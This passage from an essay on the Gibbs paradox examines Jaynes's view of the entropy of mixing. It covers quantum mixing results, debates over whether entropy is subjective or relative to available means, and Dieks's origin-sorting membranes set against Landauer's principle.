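His complaint is more convincing about textbooks than about specialists, among whom the idea has since become common. Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, credit several authors with recognizing that a system has many entropies. Dieks (2018), in *The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality*, describes an apparent consensus that the sudden drop in the thermodynamic entropy of mixing is not mysterious, because in any actual situation two gases either can be separated or can't. McGlynn, who writes for physics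 teachers, still considers Jaynes's treatment largely forgotten. The 1992 essay mainly added the worked example with pistons and the restated second law.

### A quantum observer who cannot tell the gases apart

Jaynes's example assumes that an observer who cannot tell two gases apart can get no work from mixing them. Yadin, Morris and Adesso (2020), in *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox*, found that this is false for quantum gases.

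Their model box contains d cells of equal energy, half on each side. At the start, n spin-up particles are on the left and n spin-down particles are on the right. Spin here stands for any two-valued property that distinguishes the gases. Both observers can couple the particles to a heat bath and to a device that stores work. The informed observer can use position and spin, but cannot turn one kind of particle into the other. The uninformed observer can use only position. If the particles are classical, the uninformed observer gets no more work from two different gases than from one, as Jaynes held.

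Quantum mechanics links position and spin. If there is one particle on each side and both are bosons, the state of the pair must stay the same when the particles swap both position and spin. Under this swap, the position and spin parts of the state can either both stay the same or both change sign. A pair with opposite spins is an equal superposition of these two cases, but in a pair with the same spin, neither part changes sign. The spins therefore affect the symmetry of the position part, and the uninformed observer can test that symmetry.

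A balanced beam splitter, which sends each particle either way with equal probability, can do this. The particles come out together if the position part stays the same under a swap, and separately if it changes sign. Optics researchers use this behavior, the Hong–Ou–Mandel effect, to tell whether two photons have the same polarization, using equipment that doesn't respond to polarization.

With more particles there are more symmetry patterns. In a sparse gas, hardly any cell holds two particles, so a microstate consists of a choice of 2n occupied cells and an arrangement of spins among them. There are (2n)!/(n!)² such arrangements. A classical uninformed observer cannot tell any of them apart, but a quantum uninformed observer can distinguish exactly that many states, each a superposition of arrangements. The quantum observer loses almost nothing by ignoring the spins, so mixing gives that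 observer nearly the full entropy increase, with a shortfall of about k(½ ln n + 0.6).

The formulas of Yadin and colleagues give these entropy increases for a very sparse gas, in units of k:

| Particles on each side | Different gases, informed observer | Different gases, uninformed observer | Identical gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 33.3 | 31.1 | 2.2 |
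| 6.02 × 10²³ | 8.3 × 10²³ | 28 less than the informed observer | 28 |

With one particle on each side, the uninformed observer can extract no more work from different gases than from identical ones. With a mole on each side at 300 K, the uninformed observer could extract 3.46 kJ, only about 10⁻¹⁹ J less than the informed one. The derivation assumes that d is much larger than n², which is false for a mole of any ordinary gas. But the general formula in the same paper covers denser gases, and for a mole of helium it still gives a shortfall of only a few tens of k.

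Nobody has extracted work from a gas in this way. The apparatus would have to respond to superpositions that entangle large numbers of cells, and Yadin and colleagues think engineering it could be as complex as building a universal quantum computer. They suggest looking for the effect in ultracold atoms held in optical lattices.

This result changes one step of Jaynes's account, because zero entropy of mixing would not predict every possible experiment on argon before the discovery of Whifnium. A quantum machine that acts only on the atoms' positions could extract work from mixing A1 with A2. The reference-class argument still stands, because the symmetry pattern is one more macrovariable, and an observer who only counts the particles in each cell still gets no work. An observer who could control the symmetry pattern would get 3.46 kJ of work from mixing A1 with A2 and practically none from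 mixing A1 with A1, and so could discover without Whifnium that argon comes in two kinds.

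## Does this make entropy subjective?

When chemists discover Whifnium, the entropy they assign to a box of unmixed argon changes, although nothing in the box has changed. This may seem to make entropy purely subjective. Quanta Magazine described entropy in December 2024 as "less a fact about the world than a reflection of our growing ignorance," and *Work and entropy of mixing in isolated quantum systems* (2025) calls Jaynes's entropy a subjective measure.

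Such descriptions conflate the claim that entropy is relative to the variables someone can measure and control with the claim that it is a fact about what someone knows. The argon example supports the first claim much better than the second.

### Knowledge without a piston

Suppose a chemist learns that argon comes in two kinds, and that a box holds pure A1 on the left and pure A2 on the right. The chemist has no Whifnium and no other way to separate them. When the chemist removes the partition, the gases mix and do no work, just as they would if the chemist had never heard of the two kinds.

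Suppose an engineer fits the box with both pistons, connects them to a weight and leaves. A passer-by who knows no chemistry releases the catch, and the gases do 3.46 kJ of work lifting the weight. The engineer had to know something to build the machine, but the work doesn't depend on what anyone knows while it runs.

An operator's ignorance can reduce the work obtained, though usually by very little. If the gases swapped sides, they would press the two pistons against each other and nothing would move. An operator who didn't know which gas was on which side would have to find out. The missing information is one bit, equivalent to kT ln 2 of work, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J.

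In an engine that Leo Szilard described in 1929, a partition traps one molecule in half of a box. Someone who knows which half, which is one bit of information, can get kT ln 2 of work by letting the molecule push the partition. Someone with the same equipment who doesn't know can't count on getting any. The work a person can get therefore depends on their information as well as their equipment, but the information only helps if the equipment can use it.

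Jaynes wrote that the chemists' new knowledge matched their new control "because it is due to" that control. He also allowed chemists who own the pistons to ignore them and go on using zero for the entropy of mixing. If entropy depended only on what chemists know, they would be wrong to do this, because they can't forget about A1 and A2.

### The fish reply

Jaynes did not avoid the word "subjective." He answered the charge with a comparison to fishing. The size of a catch is an objective fact that anyone can check by counting, but it depends on what the angler knows about how fish behave. He added that anyone who condemns whatever depends on human information must condemn all science and all education. He thought the work we can extract from a system obviously depends on our information about its microstate, because with that information we know which interactions will extract energy.

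The comparison shows that a quantity can depend on information and still be measurable, but not that entropy is such a quantity. A critic can say that entropy is like the number of fish in the lake, which does not depend on the angler. Jaynes needs a separate argument, and the piston example provides one. Entropy is supposed to determine how much work one can reproducibly extract, and that amount differs between the two chemists. His comparison also fits the claim about control, since an angler who knows everything about fish but has no rod or net can't catch any.

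### A glass of water that someone knows completely

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, took the claim about knowledge much further in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008). He imagines a glass of water about which you know only that its temperature is 72 degrees. "Saint Laplace" then tells you the exact position and velocity of every atom, so the missing information drops to zero. Leaving quantum effects aside, Yudkowsky says that knowing more about the water makes it colder. It is "cold in a genuinely thermodynamic sense," because you could take electricity out of it and leave an ice cube behind.

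The argument relies on Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that separates fast molecules from slow ones at a gate. Sorting the molecules lowers their entropy, but if the demon has to inspect them first, the inspection creates enough entropy to cancel the reduction. A demon that already knows where the molecules are can skip the inspection and avoid creating that entropy.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a toy model in which the water and the demon's memory each have four possible states. The memory's state matches the water's, so the pair has only four possible joint states. A physical process can then bring the water to state 1 in every case and leave the memory unchanged. This maps the four joint states to four distinct joint states, as Liouville's theorem requires. Without the match, the process would have to map sixteen joint states to four, which the theorem forbids.

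On this account, knowledge is a physical correlation between a memory and the water, and Yudkowsky rejects the word "subjective" for it. A 250-gram glass of water has an entropy of roughly 1,000 J/K, so the memory would need about 10²⁶ bits to specify its microstate. Using that memory in a room at 295 K could yield nearly 300 kJ of work. Clearing it for reuse would take at least as much work, because erasing a bit raises entropy elsewhere by at least k ln 2 (Landauer's principle).

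The list of positions and velocities is not enough to make the water cold. Myrvold (2023), in *Two Sciences Called “Thermodynamics”*, discusses the same case with an angel in place of the saint. He recasts the question about entropy as one about available energy, asking whether you can now get more work out of the system, and answers that "it depends on the means available for manipulating the system." Someone with ordinary pistons and the angel's list is in the same position as the chemist without Whifnium. The water is cold only for someone who also has a machine that can act on individual molecules before the list goes out of date, and Yudkowsky assumes such a machine.

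### "In the mind"

About six years later, *Entropy and Temperature*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, defended Yudkowsky's claim in three steps. Probabilities describe what someone knows, so they are "in the mind." We calculate entropy from probabilities, so it must be there too. So must temperature, because it is defined by the rate at which entropy S rises with energy U (1/T = ∂S/∂U). The post also quotes at length Jaynes's passage on second law trickery.

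One reader objected that falling into the sun would scatter your atoms, and not because of anything in the mind. Another replied that an ice-cold woodchipper would scatter them just as well, and that only the distinction between thermal and mechanical energy depends on the observer.

In the most careful objection, someone takes a can of beer out of ice at 273 K and puts it, with bits of ice still stuck to it, into a pot of boiling water at 373 K. At that moment an all-knowing being reveals the state of every water molecule. By the post's definition, the water is now at 0 K. Yet the ice melts, the beer warms up and a thermometer in the pot still reads 373 K. We would have to say that heat flowed from water at 0 K to beer at 273 K.

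The post's author replied that the water at first does work on the can, because its fast molecules, whose motions we know, strike slower ones. But nobody knows the state of the beer, so uncertainty about the water grows extremely quickly, and the energy is soon transferred as heat. The author wrote, "One observer's work is another's heat, essentially." The objector accepted this and called the remaining discomfort mainly aesthetic.

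The reply is consistent, but it leaves temperature without most of its uses. Everyone, including the person who calls the water 0 K, uses 373 K to predict that the ice will melt. The definition doesn't even give 0 K without a further assumption. If you would know the exact microstate whatever the energy, entropy is zero at every energy, so the slope ∂S/∂U, which equals 1/T, is zero and the temperature is infinite. To get 0 K, you have to assume that the added energy arrives in an unknown form, so that entropy rises steeply from zero.

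Jaynes's 1992 essay supports only part of this. In it, Jaynes says that entropy represents human information and is not a property of the microstate. But temperature is one of the macrovariables that his experimenters observe or control, and the informed and uninformed observers in his piston trick agree about it throughout. His general definition of entropy is also a maximum constrained only by the macrovariables, so two people who use the same variables get the same entropy even if they have different hunches about the molecules.

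The claim that probability is in the mind is also less secure than it looks. If the outcomes of quantum measurements are truly random, some probabilities are features of the world. When questioned, the post's author admitted having trouble defending the claim for these measurements without assuming the many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome occurs.

Defenders of the slogan on LessWrong have also replied that "in the mind" doesn't require consciousness, only a model of the world, and that any rational agent with the same model and information will calculate the same entropy. This position is reasonable and close to Jaynes's, but "in the mind" is a misleading name for it.

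Philosophers have raised the commenters' objection too. Myrvold quotes Karl Popper, who found it absurd that hot air should escape from a bottle because of our ignorance, and David Albert, who asked how ignorance could help make milk dissolve in coffee. Myrvold replies that nobody has ever claimed that ignorance causes these processes. He separates the study of how matter settles into equilibrium from the study of what agents with limited means and information can do with matter. Entropy defined by information belongs to the second study and was never meant to explain why milk spreads through coffee.

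### Relative but not subjective

Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, argue that entropy depends on resources but is not subjective. In their version of the Gibbs paradox, Alice can separate two gases, A1 and A2, and Bob can't, so the entropy of mixing is positive for Alice and zero for Bob. They compare this to special relativity, where the time between two events depends on the reference frame, but everyone agrees on its value in any given frame. Similarly, everyone can agree that the entropy of mixing A1 and A2 is zero if the variables are temperature, pressure and volume, and 11.5 J/K if they include the positions of the pistons.

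They also challenge the idea, which goes back to Maxwell, that one observer's work is another's heat. In quantum mechanics, one can split the change in a system's average energy into work, which comes from changing the external forces on the system, and heat, which comes from the system's interaction with its surroundings. By that rule, the boiling water heats the beer whatever anyone knows about its molecules.

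Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, agree with the verdict but think that appeals to objective quantum probabilities miss the source of the problem. They rely instead on passivity. A state is passive if no cycle of changes to the external controls can extract work from it. They also find the choice between "objective" and "subjective" too crude, and want separate categories for what depends on knowledge, on relations and on available means.

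An observer's means can include the quality of their instruments. In *Coarse-Grained Quantum Thermodynamics*, Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2026) studied how limited precision affects the definition of thermodynamic quantities. They found that coarse-grained quantities often lead to different conclusions from fine-grained ones, but their subtitle still describes the laws as independent of observation.

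Zhang, who defends a purely informational reading, answers the charge of subjectivity by arguing that information determines how much work one can extract in a controlled way. This is true of Szilard's engine, but with two different gases the membrane responds to the molecules whether or not anyone knows which are which.

The comparison with relativity has a weakness. Reference frames are all equally valid, but Alice's description of the gases is more detailed than Bob's. She can work out what Bob would say, but he can't do the same for her without learning that there are two gases. If some descriptions are better than others, perhaps one is best and gives the true entropy.

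### Is the uninformed chemist just using a bad model?

The mathematician Arnold Neumaier takes roughly this view in *Entropy and knowledge*, an entry in an online physics FAQ. Engineers calculate the entropy of a glass of water from a few variables such as temperature and pressure, and nobody's knowledge is an input. Knowledge only helps one judge whether a description applies, for instance whether the water is in equilibrium. Someone who leaves out a relevant quantity and then maximizes the missing information gets a wrong equation of state, not an equally good entropy.

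Neumaier's example is heavy water. A model that distinguishes ordinary water molecules from those containing deuterium, the heavy isotope of hydrogen, gives essentially the same results for tap water as a simpler model that doesn't. For water enriched with deuterium, the results may differ measurably, which would prove the simpler model inadequate.

Neumaier thinks Jaynes wrongly trusts a model's entropy when the model clearly fails to match experiment. If you calculate the energy of a damped oscillator while ignoring the damping, you get the wrong energy, and nobody attributes the error to the observer's knowledge. Neumaier maintains that two adequate models always give the same entropy, and that a coarser description describes a different system.

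This is right about anyone who uses the pistons and still assigns zero. That person will predict no work but measure 3.46 kJ, and Jaynes would tell them to look for a missing variable. But before the discovery of Whifnium, the zero matches every measurement that chemists can make. A model is adequate or inadequate for some range of experiments, and by choosing the macrovariables Jaynes meant choosing that range. Neumaier comes close to agreeing, because he defines a physical system by which observables are accessible. He therefore treats Jaynes's single box with two entropies as two different systems.

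Adequate models also don't always agree. Chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, about 76% and 24%. A model that distinguishes them gives a mole of chlorine atoms 4.6 J/K more entropy than one that doesn't. Standard chemical tables leave out this extra entropy without affecting the predictions of ordinary chemistry, because it is the same before and after a reaction and cancels. Once someone starts separating isotopes, the two models also give different changes in entropy, so they disagree even if, as Neumaier could reply, only changes matter.

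### Where the regress stops

Saunders argues that Jaynes's regress of ever better-informed observers must end. Atoms of the same isotope in the same state match exactly in mass, charge and every other permanent property, because quantum theory treats particles of one kind as excitations of a single field. No one will ever find a membrane that separates two samples of such atoms, so their zero entropy of mixing is a physical fact. For colloids and stars, which are never exactly alike, Saunders accepts a more pragmatic view.

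Jaynes could accept most of this. He wrote that if "identical" means anything, it means that no apparatus could determine which side a molecule came from, "short of having followed its entire trajectory." His invented argon was a hypothetical example, not a prediction about real argon. Exact identity also has physical effects, since the quantum machine of Yadin and colleagues would extract work from two kinds of atom but practically none from a single kind.

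If atoms are exactly identical, there are no new kinds left to discover, but we still have to choose which variables describe the gas. Helium-3 atoms are all of one kind, yet their nuclear spins can keep their direction for hours. If the spins point up on one side of a box and down on the other, anyone whose equipment responds to spin would treat the helium as two gases, while everyone else would treat it as one.

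Saunders's own theory allows for such cases. He imagines a box of coins that slide around without flipping, so that heads-up and tails-up coins behave as two kinds. If you shake the box hard enough to flip them, there is only one kind. A difference counts only if it lasts and affects how the objects move. Whether it does is a physical question, but the answer depends on how long the experiment takes and what forces the experimenter can apply. Saunders is right that the regress has an end, but Jaynes's point about choosing variables still holds short of that end.

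### A membrane that sorts molecules by origin

Dieks (2010), in *The Gibbs Paradox Revisited*, bases a different challenge on Jaynes's exception for anyone who had followed a molecule's whole trajectory. He imagines a membrane that lets through molecules that started on the right and stops those that started on the left, even if all of them are the same gas. In classical physics, each molecule's position and velocity carry traces of where it has been, so tiny computers in the membrane could, in principle, calculate its origin each time it hit. With a second membrane that does the opposite, the gas would push the two apart and do 2NkT ln 2 of work, as two different gases would. Dieks concludes that even a single gas has an entropy of mixing of 2Nk ln 2 at the microscopic level, and that thermodynamics gives zero because it does not take into account where molecules come from.

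Dieks applied the same argument to dilute quantum gases, whose particles can follow separate paths. In 2018 he argued that it holds even without such paths. A perfect measurement can distinguish the state of a particle that starts on the left from any state on the right. If the particles don't interact, their states remain distinguishable in this way as they spread out, so a skilful enough demon could still sort them.

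Saunders replies that this demon would need to follow more than 10²⁰ interacting particles to equilibrium and beyond, and he calls such powers "not super-human, but supernatural." Maxwell's demon, by contrast, was only a tiny mechanism. Saunders also argues that once the gas has reached equilibrium, no local force acts differently on molecules that started on the left and those that started on the right.

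Calculations for real gases support Saunders. An argon atom at atmospheric pressure travels about 200 times its own diameter between collisions, and each collision multiplies any error in its direction by roughly that factor. An error of one part in 10²⁰ ruins the calculation after about nine collisions, or roughly two nanoseconds. In an ideal gas whose particles never collide, the demon would only have to trace reflections off the walls.

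Dieks's best reply is that technology changes which powers count as impossible. In Hahn's spin echoes, a radio pulse recovers order that seemed lost, without anyone calculating any spin's path. Robertson and Prunkl cite this as a case where experimenters can now do something very close to reversing every particle's motion, which physicists once thought hopeless.

But origin still differs from chemical kind in a way that doesn't depend on skill. Suppose the membranes have extracted work from a single gas and someone slides the partition back. The gas is in the same macrostate as before, so if the membranes could simply repeat the process, they would extract unlimited work from a single heat bath. But repeating it requires a new record of which molecules are now on which side, at one bit per molecule. By Landauer's principle, clearing the old record takes at least 2NkT ln 2 of work, which is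 all the work the membranes extracted. Myrvold regards that principle as a consequence of the second law, although some philosophers dispute its proofs.

Chemical membranes need no such record, because they separate molecules by composition. Like Yudkowsky's demon, Dieks's membranes use up a memory to get work from a gas that looks the same before and after. For an experimenter without such a memory, the entropy of mixing argon with itself is still zero.
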